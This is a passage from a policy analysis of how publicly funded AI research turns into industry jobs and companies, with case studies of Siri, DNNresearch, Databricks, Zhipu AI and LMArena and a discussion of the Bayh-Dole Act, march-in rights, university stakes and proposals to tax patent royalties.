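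The result that NSF publicised is weaker. In Cincinnati, people in health care and social assistance who worked for an "AI-exposed" employer earned 2.12 times as much as others in the same sector. An employer counts as exposed if it has hired at least one person with a background in AI research, so large employers are more likely to qualify. If, for example, one hire in 1,000 has such a background, an employer that has hired ten people has a 1% chance of being exposed, and one that has hired 5,000 has a 99% chance. The exposed group would then include the big hospitals, which employ surgeons, while most small care homes and nurseries would be in the other group. This alone could explain much of the difference in pay.

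The method does not yet compare researchers paid by grants with similar people who were not, so it can show that public money was present in a researcher's training but not that it was necessary. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires a review of whether NSF's technology programmes have created jobs. In *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025), a collection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, Owen-Smith wrote that "to the best of my knowledge, nobody can provide that documentation". NSF is now spending another $10 million over three years to extend the project to New Jersey and then to about ten more states. NSF has an interest in the results because the project assesses its own grants.

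### A return on training or a loss of teachers

Some people see the hiring of researchers by firms as a return on public spending, and others see it as a drain on universities, often with different researchers in mind. Graduates who join companies are doing what most public spending on education is meant to achieve, and the companies pay for their skills through salaries. When professors leave, later students lose the training those professors would have given them.

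Eastwood reports that about 70% of people with a new doctorate in AI went to companies by the early 2020s, up from 20% two decades earlier. If each professor trains 15 doctoral students in a career, only one of them needs to become a professor to keep the number of professors the same, so the other 14, or 93%, could leave. By that estimate 70% is sustainable, although there is less room for the number of professors to grow if some of the other 30% also choose not to teach.

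Universities needed to grow, but the number of AI research faculty has stayed roughly flat since 2006, while hiring by companies has risen eightfold. The professors who leave are more prominent than they used to be. Gofman and Jin found that at universities that lost AI professors, those who left received about 5% of the AI faculty's citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% by 2018.

Defenders of high salaries reply that the pay attracts more students into the field, who would eventually replace the people who leave. Some evidence supports this. The number of AI researchers in American industry rose from about 7,500 in the 2000s to 18,000 in the 2010s, while universities also took on more doctoral students. Gofman and Jin found that universities which lost professors attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships as before, so the departures did not put off the best applicants.

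Neither finding shows that pay was the cause. Students might have come because the research was exciting, or because immigration brought in people who had already chosen the field. High pay cannot produce more doctorates without people to supervise them, and a company that offers a large salary to a student halfway through a doctorate may leave the field with fewer fully trained researchers. The reply is probably right about demand for places, but it is much less certain how many people end up qualified to teach. Data on applications, places and completed doctorates at the universities that lost professors would help settle the question, but neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Gofman and Jin collected them.

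Some of the most recent worries are about losing independent experts. Frazier and Chandar (2026) argue in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern AI as professors and students leave. They point out that staff at the leading companies use models months ahead of anything the public can buy, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day a person works. A professor who stays at a university may therefore fall behind. Chesterman and Loy write that company research on AI safety focuses more on testing models before release than on problems such as bias once people are using them. If so, the public would lose professors' research as well as their teaching when they leave.

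Some researchers take a second job but keep their university post. The share of AI academics with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Payroll records omit most consulting, so the real figure is higher. Holding both jobs keeps researchers teaching and may bring knowledge back from the company, but it also gives the company a say in what they work on.

Sanders and Schneier think universities should stop trying to match industry pay and offer intellectual freedom instead. They cite research showing that companies that let their scientists publish can hire them for about 20% less than those that don't. This gives universities a real but limited advantage, since taking 20% off the $1.94 million that top industry researchers earned in 2021 leaves about $1.55 million, four times what the top 1% earned at universities. Freedom to publish is more likely to keep researchers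 in the middle of the pay range, who do most of the teaching and face a smaller pay gap.

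## How university laboratories become AI companies

Some researchers start a company instead of joining one, as 62 of the professors in Gofman and Jin's study did. Students and junior researchers also start companies. The founders usually take their research with them, sometimes under a contract with the university.

### The steps from grant to company

The traditional route starts with a public grant. If the research leads to a possible invention, the researchers report it to their university's technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an American university must then report the invention to the federal agency that funded the work. If the university keeps ownership, it can apply for a patent and license the invention to a company, which may belong to the inventors.

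The company next raises venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in young firms knowing that most will fail and hoping that one or two will grow enormously. These investors get their money back when a larger company buys the start-up or when the start-up floats (sells shares on a stock exchange).

Few research projects become companies. Winarsky, Mark and Kressel report in *The development of Siri and the SRI Venture Creation Process* that SRI, a Californian institute that was one of ARPA's main AI centres, works on more than 2,000 projects a year and creates two to four companies from them. Over 17 years it created more than 50 companies, four of which went public.

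AI projects often leave this route before the patent stage. A drug patent covers the molecule itself, but a rival can often match patented software by writing different software. AI researchers also tend to publish their papers and code as soon as they can, and in Europe publishing first normally rules out a patent. Once the code is public, a company that builds on it, including one founded by the researchers, may need no contract with the university.

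### Siri

Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, followed the traditional route fairly closely. In 2003 DARPA asked SRI to lead a project called CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". The agency wanted software to help commanders and their staff manage information. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), DARPA had the team build an office assistant because the researchers came from about 20 universities and offices were the one setting they all knew.

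Accounts of CALO's cost differ. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes CALO as the institute's part of a five-year, $150 million DARPA programme with more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions. Winarsky and colleagues, two of whom were SRI executives, put the cost of CALO alone at more than $150 million. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* reports a $22 million award to the institute in 2003.

Siri also drew on work that DARPA did not pay for. In 2002 SRI began its own study of why people hardly used the internet on their phones, and concluded that the services took too many clicks. Phone companies sponsored some of the research that followed. In 2006 Adam Cheyer, who had worked on this study and on CALO, led a small team that wrote a program called Active, which SRI paid for from internal funds. Active, which became the core of Siri, interpreted requests, such as one for a hotel room, then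 passed the details to booking and review websites and combined the results. A commercial program turned the speech into text. Nuance, one of the two leading suppliers of such programs, was an earlier SRI company.

SRI turned the project into a separate company in 2007 or 2008 (its own accounts differ). The first investors valued the company at $10 million before putting in $8.5 million, which gave them 46% of it (8.5/18.5). In December 2009 new investors valued it at $50 million before putting in $15 million, which gave them 23%. If the company issued no other shares, SRI, the founders and the staff together still held about 42%.

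Siri appeared as a free iPhone app in February 2010, and people downloaded it 200,000 times by the end of the first weekend. Its revenue was a few thousand dollars. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, called the same week, and Apple bought the company in April for a reported $150 million to $250 million, according to Xconomy. The sale was SRI's second most valuable deal ever, after Nuance.

When Xconomy suggested that $150 million was a lot for taxpayers to spend on something Apple now owned, Norman Winarsky, SRI's head of ventures, disagreed. He said that SRI had licensed only a small part of CALO's intellectual property to Siri and that another company based on CALO would soon follow. He also argued that "consumer revenue is what drives future products, rather than our taxes".

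Winarsky had an obvious interest in defending the sale, but the history of Active supports his first point. Most of the $150 million paid for research that Siri never used, so comparing that sum with the sale price is misleading. But SRI's internal funds were not wholly private. The federal government paid for more than 80% of the institute's research, and some of the money SRI spent on Active probably came from its earnings on that work.

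Carnegie Mellon University, whose scientists worked on CALO, traces part of Siri's technology to its laboratories. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a private university in New York State, also made a claim, but it was based on a 2007 patent that Rensselaer said Siri infringed, not on any role in building Siri. Apple settled the case in 2016 for $24.9 million (MacRumors, 2016). The company that held Rensselaer's licence planned to give the university about half, but Rensselaer had not yet agreed to that share.

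### DNNresearch

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up the company DNNresearch in Toronto in 2012, the year their image-recognition network won the field's main contest. NSERC and CIFAR had supported Hinton's research for most of the previous 25 years. The American military had not funded it, partly by his own choice. Hemmadi (2025), in *Google gives University of Toronto $10M for new AI role*, writes that Hinton left the United States in the late 1980s because he opposed military funding of AI.

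Hemmadi calls DNNresearch a "shell startup" because it existed mainly to be bought. Google won an auction against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind (then still independent) and paid $44 million, according to Fortune (2023). According to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, the university's technology transfer office worked with the founders to complete the sale, and the terms were not announced. Google also agreed to support Hinton's graduate students and let him split his week between Google and the university.

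The price comes to nearly $15 million per founder. Google's engineers could already read the 2012 paper for free, so Google was paying for what the three founders knew beyond it, and to keep them from joining its rivals. The sale was closer to hiring than to buying a business. Starting a company allowed the founders to hold an auction, and they probably earned far more from it than they would have from three separate job offers.

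Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Meanwhile the Canadian government began to spend more on AI. It asked Hinton and others for advice in 2016, and Sandusky reports that the resulting national strategy helped launch three AI institutes, including one in Toronto. In December 2025, nearly 13 years after the sale, Google voluntarily gave the University of Toronto C$10 million for a research post named after Hinton, and the university agreed to match the gift.

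### Apache Spark and Databricks

Spark is a program that splits work on very large data sets among many computers. Earlier systems wrote intermediate results to disk after each step, which was slow for machine learning because machine learning goes over the same data repeatedly. Spark keeps the data in the computers' memory between steps. Matei Zaharia, a doctoral student at Berkeley, started Spark in 2009, and Berkeley published the code in 2010.

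The first Spark paper, from 2010, acknowledges support from two Californian state programmes, more than a dozen companies and Canada's NSERC. The large federal grants came later. Zaharia's team belonged to the AMPLab, which had eleven professors and more than 40 students. DBMS2's *Introduction to Spark, Shark, BDAS and AMPLab* (2012) put the lab's planned budget at $30 million over six years, half from government and half from industry. NSF awarded $10 million from April 2012, according to the grants database Grantome. A contract under a DARPA programme, run by the Air Force's research laboratory, added $9 million over four and a half years from September 2012.

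Judging by the 2010 paper, federal money did not pay for the original idea. In its final report on the military contract, *The Berkeley Data Analysis System (BDAS)* (2017), the UC Berkeley laboratory says it needed the money to rewrite large parts of its code, build a debugging tool and connect its software to programs that people already used. Its other funding did not cover such engineering.

Arrow and Nelson would have expected a company to do this kind of work because it is close to the market, and Databricks soon had good commercial reasons to do it. The military contract is therefore more likely than most of the grants behind AI to have crowded out private spending. But Berkeley gave the improvements away, which a company might not have done, and by 2017 thousands of companies were using Spark.

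Seven people from the Spark project, including Zaharia and the professor Ion Stoica, founded Databricks in 2013. That year the project moved to the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that looks after free software. Databricks sells access to a version of Spark that it runs for its customers. Like Amazon and IBM, which also sold Spark services, it needed only the licence from Berkeley that everybody had. In a statement published by insideBIGDATA, Databricks promised to keep Spark open and said the project had more than 1,000 contributors from over 250 organisations. Databricks' advantage, like Nvidia's with Brook, was that it employed the people who knew the software best.

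Databricks raised $5 billion in August 2026 at a valuation of $190 billion (Reuters, *Databricks valued at $190 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). In November, Dina reported that the company was in early talks about another round and that its chief executive thought going public would be a distraction for now (*Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*, 2026).

Databricks' August valuation is 10,000 times the two federal awards. That ratio overstates what the grants contributed, because private investors have since put in billions of dollars and the company's own engineers wrote most of what it now sells. It also leaves out what thousands of other firms gained from Spark, which may be worth more to the public than any share of Databricks would have been.

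### Zhipu AI

Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, came out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie, a computer science professor there, had worked for years on AMiner, a system that searches research papers and maps the links between their authors. Members of the laboratory founded Zhipu in 2019 to commercialise the laboratory's work.

The laboratory then turned to language models. Its first paper on the GLM design, which gave Zhipu's models their name, acknowledges a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and support from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an institute backed by the city and national governments. Grants of this type are worth a few million yuan, or several hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of CALO's funding.

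Training a large model cost far more, and the company helped to pay for it. The 2022 paper on GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, lists Zhipu as a funder alongside the Chinese science foundation. Public money had supported the professor and students who designed the method, and within three years the company they had founded was paying for experiments that their university could hardly have afforded. The case therefore fits poorly with the usual order, in which research comes first and the company follows.

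The American government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, which restricts the company's access to American technology. A year later Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong and raised about $560 million. By then Chinese local governments had also invested in it. Zhilin Yang, who also co-wrote the GLM paper, founded a rival company, Moonshot AI, in 2023, so the same publicly funded research helped at least two companies.

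### LMArena

LMArena runs a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Students and researchers at Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and AI developers began to quote their models' rankings when they launched new ones. In 2025 two of the researchers and Stoica, the Databricks co-founder, turned it into a company.

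It raised $100 million that year at a valuation of $600 million, and $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment arm, which invests its pension fund and endowment, co-led both rounds. The public university that employed the researchers therefore bought its shares like any other investor, whatever rights it had in the research.

Companies supplied most of the named support for LMArena's research, as they did for Berkeley's vLLM. The 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena lists support from more than a dozen firms and a university in Abu Dhabi, but from no American government agency. LMArena is therefore weak evidence that public research grants create AI companies, although a count of university start-ups would include it.

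### The leading model developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek started without any publicly known licence from a university. Companies seldom have to publish these licences, so a minor one may exist, but nothing suggests that any of the four began with a university's invention.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges from wealthy donors. Its founders included Sutskever, who came from Google, and two researchers finishing doctorates at Berkeley and New York University. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, including Kaplan, the Johns Hopkins professor who worked on scaling laws.

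DeepMind's links to universities were just as personal. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of its three founders, met at University College London, in the research unit that Hinton had set up with money from the Gatsby charity. They founded the company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Vlad Mnih, who led some of its early breakthroughs, had trained at Toronto.

Of these companies, DeepSeek is the furthest from public research. Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, a public institution, founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund. But its engineers could still use published research, and they trained its first chat models with direct preference optimisation, a Stanford method whose inventors acknowledged US Navy support.

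Google has the strongest contractual links to universities. It started as a search company, using a method for ranking web pages that Stanford had patented and licensed to it. It later bought DNNresearch and, in 2014, two small companies started by Oxford researchers, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, for DeepMind, though the Transformer did not come from any of these deals.

If the argument that AI companies owe the public something depended on licences, it would not apply to most of the industry's leading firms. These firms mainly took trained people and published methods from public research, paying salaries to the people and nothing for the methods.

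### How many AI start-ups come from universities

Whether a company counts as coming from a university depends mostly on the definition. British universities normally count a company as a spin-out if it uses knowledge or inventions the university owns, and they record companies founded by their graduates separately. American universities generally count start-ups that depend on a licence from them. A company that downloads free university software fits neither definition, even if the people who wrote the software founded it. Other studies look only at where the founders worked or studied.

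| Company | Formal tie to a university or institute at the start | Academic founder |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Licence from SRI | SRI researcher |
| DNNresearch | University helped with the sale; terms secret | Professor and two students |
| Databricks | None needed | Professors and students |
| Zhipu AI | Technology from Tsinghua | University researchers |
| LMArena | None known | Professor and junior researchers |
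| DeepMind | None known | Two university researchers |
| OpenAI | None known | Two doctoral students |
| Anthropic | None known | Professor |
| DeepSeek | None known | None |

A count of licences would include two or three of these nine companies, and a count of academic founders would include eight. The wider count seems to give universities too much credit in some cases. Anthropic, for example, would be included because of one founder's professorship at Johns Hopkins, but the company grew out of OpenAI.

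The best national count of university spin-outs is British. *Investing in Success* (Ulrichsen, 2026) links the UK Spinout Register, a list of companies from British universities, to commercial data on investment. The register held 2,307 spin-outs in September 2025. Almost 1,700 were still active, more than 200 had been acquired and 67 had gone public. The survival rate looks better than it is, because the register includes companies founded before August 2012 only if they were still active.

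Among British AI start-ups founded between 2013 and 2024, 5% were university spin-outs, compared with 20% of those that had raised the most venture capital. Ulrichsen made this comparison for pharmaceuticals using the top 20 companies. If the AI comparison also used the top 20, the 20% represents four companies, and one more or one fewer would change the share by five percentage points. The figure is therefore only weak evidence that AI spin-outs do unusually well.

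Spin-outs are much more common among the leading companies in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where they made up 70% of the top 20, and in semiconductors, where they also made up 70%. A new drug or chip design often depends on a patent and years of laboratory work, while a new AI product may need only good programmers and rented computers. Policies designed for drug companies, such as better university patent offices, will therefore reach only a small part of the AI industry.

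Ulrichsen also found that only 30% of the spin-outs that were sold went to British companies, and that more than half of the investments of £100 million or above involved no investor based in Britain. About 46% of the spin-outs had received at least one grant from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, so taxpayers often paid for the research and then helped the company as well.

*Public Research and Innovative Entrepreneurship* (2019), an OECD study by Stefano Breschi and four colleagues, used a much wider definition. It counted a start-up as academic if a founder was a researcher, a doctoral student or a recent graduate. Of the start-ups founded between 2001 and 2016 that appear in Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies looking for investors, 14% were academic. The share was 15% among those that had received venture capital, and 23% in biotechnology.

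Recent undergraduates founded about 60% of these academic start-ups. Without them, the share falls from 14% to under 6%, close to the British figure for AI, although the two are not directly comparable because the OECD's figure covers every industry in many countries. The fall suggests that much of what people call university entrepreneurship is young people starting companies soon after their degrees. These companies do not necessarily use any research, though public money may have supported their founders' education.

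The study found that companies founded by researchers were more likely to hold patents than other start-ups, but no more or less likely to raise venture capital, go public or be acquired. Companies founded by students raised less money. The study gives no separate share for AI, and its data end before the boom in language models.

*Academic Entrepreneurs and Market Opportunities in Artificial Intelligence*, by Chattopadhyay, Honore and Won, compares the founding teams of 1,023 AI start-ups. Teams with at least one academic founder pursued 13% more markets, such as health care or finance, than teams without one.

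They attribute this to how academics choose problems. In ten hours of interviews, founders and professors told them that universities reward general questions because more colleagues can use the answers. One professor pointed out that a university without an automotive department would struggle to study how to make car batteries. General solutions suit more markets, much as Nelson expected of basic research. Companies also pursued more markets if a founder had a doctorate but no academic post. This difference shrank with each year the founder had spent in industry, which fits the explanation.

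The comparison took account of the company's age and patents, the founders' education and experience, and support from the university's technology transfer office. It could not rule out that academics who start companies already differ from those who don't, or that investors and founders with general technology seek each other out. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that companies with more markets had higher valuations and were more likely to go public or be acquired. This counts against the possibility that pursuing more markets is a sign of poor focus, but a company that raises more money can also afford to enter more markets.

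## What universities and taxpayers get back by contract

Siri and Google each began with a licence from the institution where the research took place. A licence gives a university a legal right to payment, which it does not get by publishing a paper or training a student. In the United States, one law sets most of the rules for inventions made with federal money.

### The Bayh-Dole Act

Before 1980 the American government usually owned the inventions it paid for, and had built up about 28,000 patents. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of them, according to an official figure repeated in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026). Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act took this as proof that government ownership kept inventions out of use. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the patents came from defence contractors who could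 have kept them and had not wanted to, as the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996. Jaffe and colleagues recount that universities had also begun to patent more during the 1970s, under agreements with individual agencies.

To keep an invention under the Act, a university or company must report it to the agency that funded it and disclose the federal support in a government interest statement in any patent. *Commerce Department Singles Out Harvard for Bayh-Dole March-In Rights Enforcement*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, lists further conditions. The owner must bring the invention into practical use, favour small firms when licensing it, and ensure that it is manufactured in the United States. Recipients chose not to keep about 21% of their inventions between 2020 and 2024, according to *Technology Transfer* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which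 audits federal agencies for Congress.

The government keeps a free licence to use inventions made with its funding. If the Navy funded a laboratory that patented a training method, it could use that method without paying anyone. It would still have to pay for a chatbot that a company had trained with the method, because the licence covers only the invention.

The Bayh-Dole Act requires universities to share royalties with inventors but doesn't set the proportion. Inventors commonly get about a third, and their department and the university split the rest, according to Progress Ireland, a Dublin think tank. The university may deduct its licensing costs and must spend whatever remains on more research, as IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* (2026) explains. The Treasury gets no share. The Senate's version of the 1980 bill would have made universities repay some of any windfall,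 but Congress dropped the clause, according to Thomas Woodson's essay *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Some federal research money falls outside the Act. Since 1958, NASA has been able to sign more flexible contracts, called other transaction agreements, in which the two sides negotiate who owns what. Woodson reports that some agencies now use them more often.

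### The power to march in

The Act's strongest protection for the public is the march-in right. The agency that funded an invention can order its owner to license it to another company on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The agency has to show at least one of four things:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use.
- A health or safety need is going unmet.
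- The owner is not meeting a federal regulation on public use.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States.

No agency has ever used this power, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (February 2026), and Woodson's essay said the same in the summer. Agencies have received about a dozen requests to use it, mostly about drug prices, and refused them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance and that rested partly on three patents from the University of California. The health department replied in 2023 that the drug was widely available and that the procedure would take too long to lower the price before the patents ran out.

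Later that year NIST, the government measurement laboratory that also writes the Act's regulations, published draft guidance that would let agencies treat a high price as grounds for marching in. It drew 51,762 public comments, about 91% of them in favour. Every university that commented opposed it, fearing that companies would stop licensing inventions they might have to share. By December 2025 the agencies still had not agreed on the guidance, and NIST had no date for finishing it.

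The closest any administration has come to marching in was in August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard accusing it of breaking the Act's rules and announcing plans to march in on its patents (IPWatchdog, *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, 2025). The government was in a wider dispute with Harvard at the time and had cancelled all its federal grants, which a court later restored. Six months after the letter, the GAO stated that no agency had exercised the power to march in.

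Some of the people the GAO interviewed thought the threat of march-in alone was useful because it pushes owners to put inventions to use. That effect is hard to test, and courts have never ruled on what the four conditions mean. The power has limited reach in AI because an agency can march in only on a patent. Although the GAO found many federally funded patents in computer technology, most of the methods in a language model reached companies through published papers. Even a successful march-in would give a rival company the right to use an invention but bring no money to taxpayers.

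### Who owns a professor's invention

Many European countries once had a different rule, professor's privilege, under which academics owned whatever they invented at work. Denmark, Germany, Austria, Norway and Finland all ended it between 2000 and 2007. They hoped that universities that owned patents would set up offices to license them, as American universities had done. Sweden still has the older rule.

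The best evidence on the effects of ownership comes from Norway, which changed its law in 2003. Academics there had owned their patents and kept all the income, but the new law gave universities the patents and two thirds of the income. The economists Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones (2018) compared start-ups founded by university staff with those founded by other Norwegians, so that a general slump would not distort the result. According to Progress Ireland's account of their main findings, the rate at which university staff founded companies fell by half, and by 63% among those with science or engineering degrees. The share of these companies in high technology fell from 27% to 17%. The new companies also grew more slowly, and other inventors cited the academics' patents less.

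If the remaining start-ups had earned as much on average as before, total income would have halved. For every 100 kroner academics used to earn, universities would have received 33 and academics 17, and the other 50 would not have been earned.

Hvide and Jones concluded that only a small part of the fall could be explained by academics founding companies and hiding them from the university, for instance by putting a patent in a relative's name. The small number of companies is a bigger worry. University staff founded just 128 of the 48,844 companies in the data between 2000 and 2007, which suggests a fall from very roughly 23 a year to 12, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Norway also took away a right its academics already had, and people may resent losing two thirds of something more than never having had it.

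There is less evidence from other countries. Patenting fell in Germany after its reform, while Italy's adoption of professor's privilege in 2001 had no clear effect, perhaps because it changed much else in its universities at the same time.

### What a university's shares are worth

Universities often take shares in a spin-out, either alongside royalties or instead of them. Progress Ireland puts the usual stake at 1% to 5% in the United States and 10% to 15% in Ireland. British stakes have been unusually large, with the university owning more than 30% of the company in 34% of deals and over half in some. They have fallen sharply in recent years, after a campaign by the investment firm Air Street Capital.

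The opening stake matters less than people tend to think, because every funding round creates new shares and dilutes the old ones. Suppose a university starts with 5%, and each of four rounds issues new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company. Everyone who held shares before a round then owns 80% as much of the company after it:

5% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.05%

| Stake at the start | After four rounds | Sale at $100 million | Sale at $10 billion |
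|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.05% | $2.05 million | $205 million |
| 15% | 6.1% | $6.1 million | $614 million |
| 30% | 12.3% | $12.3 million | $1.23 billion |

The smaller sale would probably bring in less than the table suggests. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If they had invested $90 million and used that right, only $10 million would be left for everyone else.

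Universities hope for large share sales, but these are rare. Google gave Stanford about 1.8 million shares as part of the payment for a licence to PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that Larry Page developed at the university with NSF support. The shares were under 1% of the company when it went public in 2004. Stanford had sold them by 2005 for $336 million, and they would be worth many times that today.

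Progress Ireland argues that Irish universities would earn more if they demanded less from start-ups, because easier terms would lead to more companies. This seems plausible given the evidence from Norway, and 2% of a company as successful as Google is worth more than 12% of one that is never founded. But the think tank presents this as a conjecture, and nobody appears to have measured what size of stake earns universities the most.

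### Why AI brings in so little

Licence income is modest even with medicine included. Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn* reports that American universities earned $3.6 billion from licences in 2023 and nearly a quarter less in 2024. The 2024 total, about $2.7 billion, is roughly 6 cents for every dollar of the $42 billion that federal agencies committed to university research in 2023. Royalties on Covid-19 vaccines probably explain part of the earlier peak. AAU, the association of leading research universities, says that many licensing offices barely break even. AAU had an interest in saying so because it was arguing against a tax on licence income, but the small totals make the claim believable.

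The national survey by AUTM, the association of university licensing staff, does not show how much of this comes from AI. Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace* reports that the survey recorded 761 new products, 1,095 start-ups and 13,729 patent applications in 2025, and all the article's examples are devices or specialised software. AI's share is probably small because of how the field works.

Researchers tend to publish first, which still leaves them a year to apply for a patent in America. But a patent on a mathematical method is hard to get and harder to enforce, since courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. The owner would also have to find out that a company was using the method, and companies now say little about how they train their models.

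The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions that can be patented, while copyright protects software code as soon as it is written. Berkeley could have charged for Spark, but Spark's licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the authorship notices. Researchers have good reasons to give software away. Free software spreads faster, other people fix its faults, and a reputation for writing it can be worth more to a young scientist than a one-third share of a small royalty.

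The knowledge companies pay most for is in people's heads, as it was when Google bought DNNresearch, and a university has no right to charge companies that hire its graduates.

When a university asks for a large share of a software company, the founders can often leave without a deal. Progress Ireland describes a researcher who tried to commercialise work done at Oxford. The university first asked for half the company, then settled for 3% of revenue. That was still too much for a business with thin margins, so the researcher rewrote all the code to cut the link with the university. At a profit margin of 10%, a royalty of 3% of sales takes 30% of the profit. The same royalty would take a much smaller share of profit from a drug company with high margins, and that company may depend on a patent it cannot work around.

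### A study that counts trillions

Supporters of the present system reply that licence income is the wrong measure, because the public's return comes through new products and jobs. In September 2026 the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns to protect the Act, published the study *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation*. According to the study, licensed inventions from federally supported research at universities and other non-profits added as much as $3.3 trillion to American gross output and as much as $1.7 trillion to gross domestic product (GDP) between 1996 and 2025. They also supported 7.6 million job-years (one job lasting one year).

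The Bayh-Dole Coalition published the study to defend the Bayh-Dole Act. Its executive director, Joseph Allen, helped to get the Act through the Senate in 1980, and before the launch the coalition told members in its *Bayh-Dole Bulletin* that they now had "strong data to make our case". The consulting firm Vital Transformation did the calculations using AUTM's surveys, which universities fill in themselves. It updated a 2022 analysis prepared for AUTM and the biotechnology industry's trade association.

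That earlier analysis starts from royalties. Universities know what licensees pay them but often not what the licensees sell, so the analysts assume a typical royalty rate and use it to estimate sales. If a university received $3 million, a 3% rate would mean sales of $100 million and a 6% rate would mean $50 million, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate. The analysts then use tables of what each industry buys from the others to add the sales of suppliers, and of the suppliers' suppliers.

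Gross output adds up every sale along that chain. If a chip maker sells a chip for $60 and another firm builds it into a device that sells for $100, gross output is $160. GDP is $100, because it counts only the value each firm adds. Nearly half of the $3.3 trillion is therefore double counting, so $1.7 trillion is the better figure to quote.

Neither figure accounts for what would have happened otherwise. The engineers at a licensed start-up would mostly have had other jobs, and a new product often takes sales from an old one. Gross output also leaves out the cost of the research. But according to Palmer, the report itself says its figures are probably too low. That is certainly true for AI in one respect, because software that a university gives away earns no royalties. A calculation that starts from royalties would value Spark at zero.

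Much of the increase in the new total is probably inflation rather than growth, because the new study uses more recent prices. AUTM's earlier figures for 1996 to 2020 were $1 trillion of GDP and 6.5 million jobs. The new study puts 2021 to 2025 at $288 billion and just over a million jobs, which leaves about $1.4 trillion for the earlier years but still about 6.5 million jobs. The 2021 to 2025 figure is about $58 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of the American economy. That is a respectable sum for one small channel, if one accepts the royalty assumption, but it measures activity connected with licences, not how much of that activity the Act caused.

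### The plan to take half

In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the federal government take half of what universities earn from patents on research it paid for. Axios suggested in *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025) that tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars might be at stake. Lutnick compared the government to an investor who provides all the money for a business and expects half the profits, and said the proceeds would pay for Social Security, the state pension system.

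Half of the universities' 2024 licensing income is about $1.35 billion, which would cover Social Security for less than half a day, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank cited by Insight Into Academia. The comparison with an investor also fails, because a royalty is not a share of the company's profit. Suppose a company with a university licence has sales of $100 million, makes $20 million in profit and pays a 3% royalty. The university receives $3 million, and the government would take $1.5 million of that. The government would take nothing more from the company's profit, of which it already collects about $4.2 million through the 21% corporate tax.

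The plan would therefore burden universities and hardly affect the companies that use their research. An AI company that used a published method would still pay nothing.

University groups objected mainly that the money keeps licensing offices open. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *A University Patent Royalty Tax Would Sabotage America's Innovation Engine* (2025) says that most of these offices already run at a loss. If half their income went to the federal government, some universities would probably patent less, and inventions that need a patent to attract investors, such as drugs, would be the most likely to suffer. Stephen Ezell of the Washington think tank objected instead that taxes from university research parks bring the government about 20 times what the royalty share would. This is less persuasive, since many firms in those parks would pay tax wherever they were, and the government could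 collect both the taxes and the royalty share.

*Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025), an article for the American Institute of Physics, describes some critics who would not mind losing the Act. Heather Wilson, president of the University of Texas at El Paso, told Congress that universities "do a lousy job" of getting inventions out into companies and that the Act may limit how much they pass on. Others argue, as Nelson did, that exclusive licences stop other scientists from using basic knowledge. They would make discoveries free, which a government with a share of the royalties would have a reason to resist.

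Lutnick's department acted on the idea in one place. On 24 September 2025 NIST issued a broad call for research proposals and warned that winners might have to pay royalties or share revenue with the department, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025). An agency could thus introduce a public share through the terms of its own grants without waiting for Congress, though it would invite a legal challenge wherever those terms conflicted with the Act.

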